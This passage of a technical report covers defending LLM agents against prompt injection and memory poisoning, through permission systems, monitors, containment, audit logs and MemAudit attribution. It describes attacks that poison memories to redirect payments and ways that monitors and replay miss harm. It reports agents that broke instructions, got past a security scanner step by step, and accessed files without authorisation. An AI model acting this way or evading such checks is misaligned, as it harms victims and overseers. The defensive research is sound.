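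Progent's rules concern tools and arguments, whereas *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines permissions over an application's data. The application describes its data as a tree. For example, a calendar contains years, which contain months, which contain days. A permission combines a branch of the tree with an action, such as reading July 2026. When the agent proposes a call, the application's code lists the permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts those the user has granted, and the call runs only if none remain.

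AC4A applies the same permissions to agents that use a web browser by hiding parts of a page before the agent reads it. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate this on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. The system relies on each application to list the required permissions correctly. If a calendar application lists only January for a call that also reads half of February, AC4A will let the agent read those two weeks without permission.

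*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) focuses on dangerous commands and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. A warning does not stop the action. On 300 test actions, Yang's 170 rules took about 2 milliseconds per action, missed 5.4% of the actions they should have blocked and raised false alarms on 2.3% of the harmless ones. Yang then had an LLM review everything the rules had not blocked. Misses fell to 0.8%, but false alarms rose to 9.0% and the typical delay grew to about 1.5 seconds. In the earlier cost rule, the LLM lowers the miss rate *m* but raises the cost per action *g*, so it makes sense only where the potential loss is large.

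These figures probably overstate AgentTrust's performance, because Yang both wrote the rules and labelled the test actions. By default, AgentTrust allows an action that matches no rule and no known risk pattern, whereas Progent would block it. An operator can change this default from allow to review, and should for an agent that handles payments.

### APEX ties each argument to a permitted source

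APEX, from October 2026, is the newest of the four systems. Before the agent reads any outside content, APEX turns the user's request into a contract that lists the effects the task permits and the permitted sources for each argument. For example, it might let the agent pay an invoice if the amount comes from the invoice and the account number comes from the company's supplier register. The contract then stays fixed, although the values are filled in as the agent works.

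When the agent proposes an effect, APEX traces each argument back to its permitted sources and tries to reconstruct it from recorded tool results. If it can't reproduce the proposed value, it refuses the call. APEX also plants unique decoy tokens in parts of the content that the agent reads but doesn't need for the task. If a token appears in a proposed argument, the agent must have used information that the task did not authorise.

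After a refusal, APEX can continue the task by rebuilding the call from verified values or by passing the verified results to a fresh agent that has not read the suspect content. The system checks the new call against the same contract and abandons the task if the same conflict recurs.

APEX was compared with 13 other defences on six benchmarks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the agent and the defence. These are the results for two of them:

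| Defence | AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success rate | ASB: harmless tasks completed | ASB: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 17.0% | 88.2% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 87.6% | 0.6% | 52.9% | 14.3% |
| APEX | 86.6% | 0% | 90.2% | 0% |

The attack success rate was also 0% on three of the other benchmarks and 0.56% on the last, which hides malicious instructions in reusable packages called skills. Against attacks adapted to the defences, the success rate with APEX stayed at 0% in three tests, while those for competing defences rose by 2 to 27 percentage points.

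Reconstructing the arguments provided most of the protection on ASB. The attack success rate returned to 57.6% without that check, but didn't change without the decoys. On MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, 6.5% of attacks succeeded without the decoys and 4.2% without the reconstruction, so each check caught attacks that the other missed.

Progent did much worse on ASB here than in its own paper, which reported a 3.9% attack success rate and little loss of useful work. The models and set-ups differ, so both results could be right. But an operator can't assume that a published figure will hold for another agent. This also applies to APEX's zeros, which no outside team produced.

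APEX covers only effects that pass through registered tools, and it depends on an accurate contract. It cannot fully express a request such as "do everything in this email", because the permitted actions would come from the email itself. The six benchmarks also focus on tools, tool servers and skills rather than memories that an attacker poisoned weeks earlier. If the contract accepted the agent's memory as a source for account numbers, the supplier's obsolete account would presumably pass the reconstruction check.

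### A policy for the invoice agent

The policy below therefore accepts account numbers only from a supplier register that the agent can read but not change. The dollar limits are invented.

| Tool | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | It is an invoice or the supplier register | Allow |
| Pay an invoice | The invoice is open, the account matches the register's current entry for that supplier, the amount is at most $2,000, and the day's automatic payments stay within $10,000 | Allow |
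| Pay an invoice | Any of these conditions fails | Escalate to the accounts manager |
| Change the register | Always | Block; a person makes the change after calling the supplier on a known number |
| Write a memory | It contains an account number or a payment instruction | Block and direct the agent to the register |
| Write a memory | It contains anything else, along with its source and date | Allow |
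| Send an email | The recipient works at the company | Allow |
| Send an email | The recipient is an outsider | Escalate to the accounts manager |
| Any other call | Always | Block |

On 30 May, this policy would block the agent from storing the supplier's payment details. If the agent worded the record so that the rule missed it, the payment on 13 July would still not match the register, so it would go to the accounts manager for approval. The approval request should show the proposed account, the account in the register and the source of the difference. If the request contains only "Approve payment of invoice 4471?", the manager has no reason to refuse.

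Most of these rules fit Progent's format, with "ask the user" as the response to calls that need escalation. The daily limit doesn't fit because a Progent rule checks the arguments of a single call, so the payment gateway has to keep the running total. The rule on memory content is the least certain, since a program has to classify free text as a payment instruction or not. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) separates hard rules, which block or escalate, from soft rules, which add a warning for later evaluation. Its example of a hard rule is a limit on high-value payments. A company that finds the memory rule too error-prone could make it a soft rule and rely on the payment rule.

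### What filters and permissions leave for an auditor

A filter helps a later audit by keeping poisoned records rare enough to trace. It can also preserve evidence if the operator quarantines rejected content instead of deleting it. For example, if an auditor traces a bad payment to a record from one supplier's PDF, they can search the quarantine for other content from the same sender, then look for similar records that the filter accepted. Quarantine also lets the operator restore good records after a false alarm.

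Permissions reduce how many effects an auditor has to check. If the invoice agent can change the outside world only by making payments and sending emails, the auditor can start with the lists of payments and sent emails. The decision log can also show why each action ran. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a control system for groups of agents, links every decision to the rule, checking stage and evidence behind it. AC4A logs which permissions allowed or blocked each access.

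APEX keeps more detail, including the tool results and contract clauses that justified each argument of an admitted call. It uses these records to resume a task after a refusal, but an auditor could also use them to trace where an account number came from.

Refused calls are useful too. For example, a blocked payment to an unknown account may reveal a poisoned memory before any money moves. The operator can investigate the refused call as if it had run. The published tests of these systems don't measure how much time this would save.

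### Common failures and their signs

Some text becomes harmful only in a later context, so a clean filter log does not show that the memory is safe. In a longitudinal test in *The Misattribution Gap*, the content filter AprielGuard let through all 170 items it checked. Signs of this failure include an important argument that appears in a memory but in no independent source, and a record that the agent uses for a very different task from the one in which it was written. Checking dates and sources again at retrieval will catch some of these cases. Adaptive attackers have defeated many published filters, so an operator should not rely on a filter alone to prevent irreversible harm.

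Permissions can also be wider than the task requires. The clearest sign is a permission the agent has held for weeks without using. Another sign is frequent requests for wider access, especially just after the agent has read outside content. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may loosen its restrictions when a tool result contains an attack. Progent requires approval for such changes by default, but an operator who approves them all automatically loses this protection. AC4A has a similar option, YOLO mode, which grants whatever permission a refused call needs. Sharma and Grossman say it offers no security beyond a log.

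Even narrow permissions can let harm through. Progent (Shi et al.) does not cover attacks that stay within the access a task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to favour one of several valid products, or false statements in the agent's answers. An operator who finds such harm should turn to the filters and the audit, since tighter tool permissions would not have stopped it.

Human approval fails when reviewers stop reading the requests. Warning signs include an approval rate close to 100%, decisions within a second or two and long runs of identical answers. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 1.0% of attacks succeeded with automatic approval, but an LLM had already drafted a restrictive policy. A reviewer who approves raw tool calls has no such protection. Asking for approval less often is a better remedy. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided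 Escalation* (2026) describes a method that predicts the expected calls from the user's task and the list of tools, and sends only the calls it flags to a slower reasoning model. An operator could add a similar step before human review, so that people see fewer requests and have time to read them.

A tool call may never reach the policy check. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) found cases in coding agents where an earlier permission step allowed or rejected an edit before the policy check could evaluate it. In some cases, a user's approval let the edit through without any policy decision. Repairs to the setup did not always last, and a fresh start could also leave the policy out. Operators can detect skipped checks by looking for actions in the tool's own log that have no matching entry in the policy log. They can also test for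 the problem after every restart or configuration change by making a harmless call that the policy should block.

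## Monitoring the agent, containing it and keeping records for an audit

Some harmful actions will get past the filters and permission rules. An output monitor, which checks actions before or after they run, is often the first safeguard that can detect them.

### Judging actions before they run or reviewing them later

A monitor that checks each action before it runs can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for the check. The LLM judge in Fokou's Parallax typically took about two seconds, so an agent that takes 200 actions in an hour would spend nearly seven minutes of it waiting. A false alarm also stops the work partway through, and the monitor has to judge each action without information about what the agent will do next.

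A delayed review doesn't slow the user down. The reviewer can be a slower, stronger model, and it can see how the session ended. Suppose an agent copies a customer list to a temporary folder, then emails the folder to an outsider ten minutes later. The copying looks routine until the email goes out. A reviewer that reads the whole session will probably recognise the leak but can't recall the email. Delayed review therefore suits actions that remain reversible for longer than it takes to detect and contain the harm.

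Monitoring every action also costs more than reviewing the finished session once. Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and a model has to read what came before an action to judge it in context. If a session has ten actions of 1,000 tokens each, the monitor reads 1,000 tokens for the first action, 2,000 for the second and so on, or 55,000 in total, while the reviewer reads 10,000. The real gap is usually smaller, because providers charge less for text the model has recently read and a monitor can read only the latest events.

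Operators can use both. The invoice agent could hold payments and outside emails until they have been judged, and a review of its new memories could run every evening. That review might have caught the missing expiry date on 30 May, six weeks before the payment.

### Rules that choose what a model judges

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, use fixed rules to choose which actions a model must judge in advance. Despite the title, their system is an output monitor, since it acts while the agent is running:

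1. The system logs the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data it exchanges with outside resources.
2. Before an action runs, a program compares it with a list of rules. Some rules look only at the proposed action, such as the type of command or a pattern in its arguments. Others also look for an earlier event. For example, a rule may match when an agent that has read sensitive data tries to send something out.
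3. If no rule matches, the action runs. Otherwise, an LLM reads the recent log, the user's task and a description of the matching rule, then rates the action as benign, suspicious or malicious.
4. After one malicious rating or three suspicious ones, the system blocks the pending action, terminates the agent and saves the LLM's explanation as an incident report.

Another LLM writes the rules and the judge's instructions. It starts with one broad rule that selects every action capable of changing something or sending information out. In each round, it studies harmful runs that the system missed and safe runs that it flagged, then proposes a revision. The system keeps the revision only if it raises the score

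J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × C/C₀

TPR is the share of harmful runs flagged, FPR is the share of safe runs flagged, C is the number of tokens used per run, and C₀ is the number used at the start. With the weight of 0.1, halving C from its starting value is worth as much as raising TPR by five percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge.

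| Actions the model judged | Harmful runs flagged (of 81) | Safe runs flagged (of 68) | Judgements per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 66 (81.5%) | 8 (11.8%) | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Those selected by the starting rule | 30 (37.0%) | 9 (13.2%) | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Those selected by the tuned rules | 59 (72.8%) | 4 (5.9%) | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Using the tuned rules instead of judging every action cut token use by 69% and halved the false alarms, but the system missed seven more harmful runs. Ten harmful runs set off an alarm only when the model judged every action. In five of them, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the log identified only by an element number, so no rule could detect what the agent had clicked. More detailed logs might have allowed the rules to catch them. In the other five runs, the relevant actions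 reached the model, but it rated them too mildly.

The detection rate depends partly on the model provider's own safety system, which raised the only alarm in 14 of the 59 detections by refusing to process the harmful material. Zhang and colleagues count a refusal as an alarm, which is a sensible default because it leaves the action blocked. Without those refusals, the detection rate might fall as low as 55.6%. The false-alarm rate is also unstable, since it was 24.2% on a separate set of validation runs.

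These were recorded runs, so the system didn't stop anything. A run also counted as detected even if the alarm came after the harmful action, which means the 72.8% figure isn't the share of harm the system would have prevented. Two simulated attacks give better evidence on timing. The system flagged all 20 attack runs just as the harmful action was about to run, raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs, and used over 80% fewer tokens than judging every action. But the harmless runs contained almost nothing that could trigger the rules, which made the savings and the lack of false alarms easier to achieve.

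The earlier cost rule can show when judging every action is worthwhile. In an invented example, tokens cost $3 per million, one run in a thousand is harmful and none of the loss is recoverable. Judging every action then costs about $0.10 more per run and catches 8.6 percentage points more of the harmful runs, which pays for itself if a harmful run causes a loss of more than about $1,150. If each false alarm also costs $5 of someone's time, the threshold rises to about $4,600, and false alarms cost more than the extra tokens.

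### OpenAI moves from single actions to whole sessions

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents that reviewed each session within 30 minutes after it ended. That may be quick enough for a coding task that takes an hour, but if an agent works for a week, the monitor may not review a harmful action from Monday until the following Monday.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems with a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had instructions to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, the company's chat service, but it published them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants in the public contest had already seen the idea and went on to use it. In another case, the model got past a security scanner by taking several steps that could each look acceptable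 alone.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the session as it develops for signs that the model is evading a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. Reviewing during the session avoids a long wait for it to end and lets the monitor judge steps together. However, the decision to continue rests with a user who may badly want the task finished.

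To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, but gave no detection rate. OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. One was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill, but it timed out. The harm was low because the command failed, so the low severity is little evidence of how the monitor would handle a similar command that worked.

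OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. How reassuring this is depends on how likely its monitors were to detect such circumvention.

### Detection delays in the 2026 incidents

On the same day, OpenAI connected its agents to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were in an evaluation separate from the internal use of the long-running model. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July.

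An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine compares this attack with two other incidents. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and the team contained the incident within an hour. In Australia, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on a government portal without authorisation on 18 June, but the responsible agency, Services Australia, was not notified until 10 September. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, identifies the portal as Medicare's and adds two more cases.

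| Incident | Dates | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI test | Not stated | Contained within an hour |
| Hugging Face attack | Attack on 11–13 July; public disclosure on 16 July; link to OpenAI's agents on 20 July | 7–9 days from the attack to the link |
| Medicare portal | Access on 18 June; notification on 10 September | 84 days from access to notification |
| False tip to Philadelphia police from an Anthropic model | Sent on 18 July | 72 days undetected |
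| Breach of three companies by Google's Gemini | Breach in May | About four months until Google confirmed it |

These delays measure different things. The AISI figure measures how quickly the team contained an incident that its monitoring had caught. The Australian figure ends with a notification, so it doesn't show when OpenAI first knew. The notification date still matters most for Services Australia, because its staff couldn't begin to investigate before 10 September unless they had noticed the access themselves.

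Harm is never audited if no monitor or person notices it. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the tuned system failed to flag 22 of the 81 harmful runs. An auditor would see those runs only if a user, an outsider or another check reported them.

Operators can reduce this gap by giving outsiders an easy way to report harm. They can also plant canaries, which are decoy files or accounts that no legitimate task would use, so any access to one is a warning. Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions helps them estimate how much harm still goes undetected. If reviewers read 300 of these sessions and find no harm, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are harmful. In a system with 100,000 unflagged sessions a month, that could still mean almost 1,000 harmful ones. The estimate also assumes that reviewers can recognise harm, which is doubtful for a poisoned memory that hasn't yet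 affected anything.

### Containing the agent

Once a monitor raises a credible alarm, the operator has to contain the agent before anyone knows the cause. On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly published ten voluntary practices for such incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The document's title refers to "super intelligence" because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use that term for AI, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

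National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the practices, which include shutting down affected runs, revoking credentials and preserving evidence. For an agent with persistent memory, a workable order is:

1. Stop the agent and cancel any actions still in its queue. If possible, suspend it instead of deleting the process, because deletion may destroy the text it was working from. Pause similar agents as well.
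2. Freeze memory writes. Other agents and background jobs may share the same memory, and they can add records or merge old ones after the first agent has stopped.
3. Revoke the agent's credentials, including any it obtained or created during the incident. Keep a list of what they were and what they gave access to.
4. Copy the state: the memory, the agent's context, the files it changed, the configuration and the logs. Do this before anyone deletes a suspect record or restores a backup.

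This report adds the freeze on memory writes to the practices that National Law Review lists, and the case for it is based on reasoning, not a test. In the MINJA attack, all users share one memory, so a poisoned record can keep influencing other users' sessions, and those sessions can write more records. A freeze stops those writes and preserves the memory as it was at the time of the alarm. Agents can still read the poisoned record, so other agents should also work without the suspect memory, or from an earlier version, until the audit is complete.

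Stopping one process is rarely enough. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack found roughly 700 agents had taken part. A credential can also remain valid after the process that used it has ended. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents pointed out that isolating a single host may not contain an agent with access to several connected services. If an operator can't confirm that the agent has stopped, they should revoke its credentials first, since that works from outside the agent.

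Some alarms should trigger a shutdown without waiting for a human. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices call for shutdown policies covering monitor outages and tampering as well as harmful actions. Outages and tampering matter because a broken monitor raises no alarms, which can look the same as good behaviour. The invoice agent's payments could stop automatically whenever the monitor fails to respond, while the agent continues to read invoices.

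Before restarting an agent, the operator should rebuild the system from verified versions and test that the monitors, logs, permission limits and shutdown controls work. National Law Review also describes replaying the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. One clean replay is weak evidence because the model may choose a different action the next time, as OpenAI acknowledged about its own replays. An operator should therefore run several.

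### Organisations outside the guidance

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits and that nobody, including an attacker, instructed it to take. This definition excludes harm caused by prompt injection and would exclude most memory poisoning, including the supplier payment if the attacker's PDF caused it. Existing guidance on cybersecurity incidents still covers such attacks, and the same containment steps work for both kinds of incident. But an operator whose response plan applies only to "control incidents" might not use it for a poisoned memory.

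The TechRadar article mainly criticises the guidance for addressing the organisations that train and evaluate agents while offering little to those the agents harm. By its count, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October, and about half affected an outside party. None of the affected organisations it lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

This is a fair criticism of who receives instructions, but the guidance does ask AI developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. It doesn't explain what an organisation should do before the notice arrives. That gap may matter more than the notice, because many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. Under such a policy, Services Australia would have had six days left to save the logs from 18 June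 after 84 days, and the logs would have expired before four months had passed.

TechRadar recommends that potential victims keep logs longer, give AI companies a contact for notifications and write notice terms into contracts. They should also revoke access in their own systems, because the practices call for an AI developer to revoke only the credentials it controls, not access that the affected organisation granted. The author is an executive at a security vendor and has a commercial interest in more monitoring, but these steps are inexpensive compared with an investigation that has no evidence.

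Companies that use agents rather than build them have separate guidance. In May, CISA (2026) announced joint advice with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK on adopting agentic AI services. NIST also plans to revise its main incident-response guide. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part may cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another may cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

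### Records for an audit

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that found that existing records of agent runs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. An auditor using such a record can't tell whether a human approved a payment before or after the agent made it.

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness, the software that runs between calls to the model, create a record whenever information moves from one place to another. This includes reading a web page, shortening the conversation history, saving a memory and taking an action. Combined with the needs of a memory audit, their scheme gives the following list:

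| Record | What to save | Use in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved memories | The identifier, version and exact text of each retrieved record, with the query | Shows that the payment details were in the agent's context on 13 July |
| Provenance | The source and trust level of each input, and the inputs behind each new memory | Traces the payment details to the supplier's PDF |
| Tool calls | The tool, arguments, result, time and credentials | Shows the amount, the account and when the payment ran |
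| Permission decisions | The decision, the policy version, the facts behind it and any human approval | Shows which rule let the payment through |
| Versions and snapshots | The model, instructions, tool descriptions and policy in use, with copies of the memory and files | Lets the auditor recreate the situation on 13 July |

The identifiers of retrieved memories matter most for the replay method, which removes one memory at a time and reruns the event. If a later job has merged or rewritten a memory, its identifier alone isn't enough, so the log also needs the memory's text as it was when retrieved.

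A memory system has to preserve the provenance of each record whenever it rewrites that record. Some systems consolidate old records into shorter ones. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, consolidation kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The supplier's "temporary procedure" could become a plain fact about the supplier in the same way. Storing a label for the source's authority with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

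An attacker can also forge provenance by writing a false source into a document. In one study, a single planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The harness should therefore label text with its source based on the tool call that returned it, and ignore any claims in the text about where it came from.

The full text of a prompt may not contain everything that influenced the model. Inference servers, which run the model, can cache earlier processing to save time. In 25 of 63 audited cases, cached data from an abandoned line of work changed a later decision, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. The snapshot should therefore identify the cache and the server session, or state that the provider doesn't reveal them.

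Sources disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. The federal practices include keeping reasoning traces, and Zhang and colleagues log them too. SC Media, a security trade publication, argues that most commercial systems don't expose the model's internal reasoning. It recommends a decision trace, which records what the agent had available at each step, what it selected and what came back. The decision trace is the better minimum for a company that rents its model. An operator with access to the reasoning can keep it to help auditors decide what to investigate, but should trust the decision trace when the two conflict, because a compromised agent may write misleading reasons.

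The agent must not be able to change any of these records. The harness should write them to a separate, append-only store, where entries can be added but not edited or deleted. Shah and Kathrotia also link the entries in a hash chain. Each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so altering or removing an entry breaks the chain. They report that, in 240 test runs with deliberately introduced faults, such records revealed violations that tool-only logs did not show, and that the fixed checks took only microseconds.

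This protection depends on an honest operator and a harness that records actions accurately. The harness also can't record actions that bypass it, but the bank's payment history and the mail server's log can reveal them because the agent doesn't write either one.

Full records contain customers' data and the attacker's text, so they create a privacy risk. Shah and Kathrotia suggest protecting identifiers with keyed hashes, which require a secret key to compute, and keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. They also recommend keeping the parts of a session that led to a memory until that memory is deleted. A company that deletes all its logs after 30 days would have lost the record of the session with the supplier's PDF by the end of June, two weeks before the agent used the memory to make the payment.

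## Tracing harm to stored memories, and when poisoning is too dense to trace

After the operator has contained the agent and copied its records, an auditor can look for the memories that caused the harm. MemAudit, a method by Tan and colleagues, does this using two clues. If a memory caused a failure, the failure should disappear when the agent runs again without that memory. A planted memory will also often contradict similar records from honest use.

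### How MemAudit ranks memories

1. The auditor collects harmful events, each with its query q\*, harmful output y\* and retrieved memories.
2. The auditor replays each event once for every retrieved memory, with that memory removed. This is counterfactual replay. The agent retrieves again from the remaining store and produces a new output yᵢ. If the log identifies the retrieved memories, the auditor can instead delete one from the logged context.
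3. A harm score h rates each output, here as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The replay score of memory mᵢ is the harm that disappears without it, added up over all events:

   CMIS(mᵢ) = h(q\*, y\*) − h(q\*, yᵢ)

4. A second score measures how far each memory in the store contradicts its neighbours, the records closest to it in meaning:

   CAS(mᵢ) = Σⱼ w(mᵢ, mⱼ) × sim(mᵢ, mⱼ)

   The sum runs over the neighbours mⱼ. A small language model estimates the contradiction w, and sim is the similarity in meaning.
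5. The auditor puts both scores on a common scale and combines them. The weight α is 0.6 by default:

   DS(mᵢ) = α × CMIS(mᵢ) + (1 − α) × CAS(mᵢ)

6. The auditor ranks all memories by DS and removes the top ones in a single batch. The store stays unchanged until then, so an early deletion can't affect the replay of a later event.

In the supplier case, the auditor would rerun the invoice of 13 July without the stored record of payment details. The replay needs a simulated payment tool, or every test would pay the invoice again. If the agent now uses the right account, the record gets the full replay score of 1. Its contradiction score is 0 because no other record concerns that supplier, so its combined score is 0.6. That still puts it at the top of the list, since a record with no replay score can reach 0.4 at most.

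The same arithmetic also makes dormant poison hard to trace. If no harmful event has retrieved a poisoned record, replay can't link it to harm, and the auditor has only the contradiction score to go on. An audit after the first complaint may therefore miss records that the attacker planted for other queries.

Replay is also noisy, because a model may answer differently each time. Suppose a harmful event recurs in 70% of reruns even when the memory is unchanged. If a harmless record is removed and the event is replayed once, there is a 30% chance that the harm won't recur and the record will wrongly look responsible. If the agent retrieved four harmless records along with the poisoned one, the chance that at least one of them looks responsible is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Adding up scores over many events reduces the effect of such errors. A company with a single incident has to replay each version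 several times and compare how often the harm recurs.

The number of replays is the number of events times the number of memories retrieved for each. Twenty events with five memories each require 100 replays, which takes little compute when the answers are short. If each replay is a shopping task of up to 15 steps, the agent could need to take 1,500 steps.

### Two poisoned records can hide each other

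Replay can fail if the attacker plants the same falsehood twice. The scores below are on the common scale, with α at 0.6.

| Record | Replay score | Contradiction score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, and the only cause of the harm | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Poisoned, beside another record that is enough to cause the same harm | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Harmless but unusual | 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

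When two records can each produce the harmful output on their own, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so both get a replay score of 0 and a combined score of 0.2. The harmless record now ranks above them, and an auditor who deletes from the top of the list would delete it first.

*TracLLM* measured this weakness by removing one text at a time from a model's context. In one example, the context for a question about a television series' release date contains both an injected order to answer "April 22, 2025" and a sentence stating that date. Removing either has little effect because the other remains. In the main tests, the attacker planted five malicious texts or instructions per question. Removing one text at a time found only 13–34% of them, depending on the dataset, while giving the model each text alone and checking whether it still produced the wrong answer found 76–87%.

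Testing each record alone would solve the example above, since both poisoned records would score 1. It fails when the harm needs two records together, such as one that defines a phrase and another that contains an instruction to print it. Shapley values, from game theory, handle both cases by averaging the effect of adding a record to every combination of the others. In the two-record example, each poisoned record gets 0.5 and the harmless one gets 0. The combined scores become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.24, which correctly ranks both poisoned records above the harmless one.

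Calculating Shapley values takes many runs for large contexts, because n records have 2ⁿ combinations. An exact calculation is feasible for an agent that retrieves five memories, which needs at most 32 runs per event compared with five for MemAudit, but not for one that retrieves 50. *TracLLM* therefore divides the texts into groups, scores each group, keeps the most suspicious ones and splits them again until single texts remain. This found 77–89% of the malicious passages. On one set of questions it took 144 seconds per case, while testing each text alone took about 2 seconds and found almost as many.

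Redundancy causes the same problem when an auditor assigns responsibility among several agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which removing one agent at a time gave no credit to an agent that another method credited with 3 points.

*SMSR* (2026) tests random subsets of memories instead of removing one memory at a time. The system retrieves more memories than it needs, runs the model several times on random selections of them, has a judge label each answer and returns the majority verdict. It is an online defence, but an auditor could use such runs to compare how often harm occurs with and without each record. The majority verdict can also fail when too many memories are poisoned. If the system draws three of ten memories and one of the ten is poisoned, 70% of the draws are clean. With two poisoned, only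 47% are clean, so the malicious answer wins if one poisoned record is enough to produce it.

An auditor who runs the model can avoid most replays by tracing which texts the model attended to. *AttnTrace* (2025) tested this on a medical agent with three malicious texts in its memory and 50 retrieved records per query. After the texts it identified were removed, the attack rarely worked. A company that rents its model usually has no access to the attention weights this method requires.

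MemAudit users can detect redundant poisoning without knowing which records are bad. If the harm persists when each retrieved memory is removed on its own, the auditor should remove them all at once. If the harm then disappears, it came from memory, and the auditor can put the records back in groups to see which groups restore it. If it remains, it has another cause, such as the query or a tool result. The context should stay fixed during this test, because if the agent retrieves again after each removal, another poisoned record may replace the one removed. The auditor should allow fresh retrieval later, when testing whether a proposed deletion will keep preventing the harm.

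### Results on question answering and shopping

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit on two tasks under the MINJA attack. In the question-answering task, the poisoned memories contain a rule that shifts the answer label whenever a question mentions food. The agent retrieves the five memories whose questions are closest in spelling to the new question. In the shopping task, the agent works in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and the poisoned memories redirect toothbrush requests to a DenTek product. The attack counts as successful only if the agent buys that product.

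In the audit, the attacked agent first ran the test tasks to produce harmful events. MemAudit then ranked and removed memories, and the agent ran the same tasks again. The contamination ratio was 0.20 for question answering and 0.15 for shopping.

Three simpler methods removed the same number of records as MemAudit did. One deleted records at random, one deleted the most frequently retrieved records, and one deleted those that most contradicted their neighbours. Two partial versions of MemAudit were also tested, one using only the replay score and the other only the contradiction score. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over ten runs.

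| Task and model | Before | Random | Most retrieved | Most contradictory | Replay score only | Contradiction score only | MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 74.0% | 67.0% | 58.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 49.0% | 52.0% | 58.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 77.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
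| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 87.3% | 69.2% | 78.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 82.2% | 77.2% | 67.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 77.7% | 66.2% | 79.1% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

The simple methods barely helped, so the improvement did not come from having fewer memories. Used alone, each of MemAudit's two scores cut the attack success rate substantially but left it at 28% or higher, while using both cut it to nearly zero. This is consistent with the scores catching different records, since a poisoned record that replay misses may still contradict its neighbours.

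### Repair fails at a contamination ratio of about a quarter

When Tan and colleagues increased the share of poisoned records, the repair stopped working abruptly. These are the attack success rates after the audit:

| Model | Questions, ratio up to 0.20 | Questions, 0.25 | Questions, 0.50 | Shopping, ratio up to 0.15 | Shopping, 0.24 | Shopping, 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 60.0% | 90.0% | 0% | 86.7% | 100% |
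| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 40.0% | 100% | 0% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 70.0% | 100% | 0% | 86.7% | 100% |

The breaking point for questions is between 0.20 and 0.25. For shopping, it could be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.24, since there were no tests in between.

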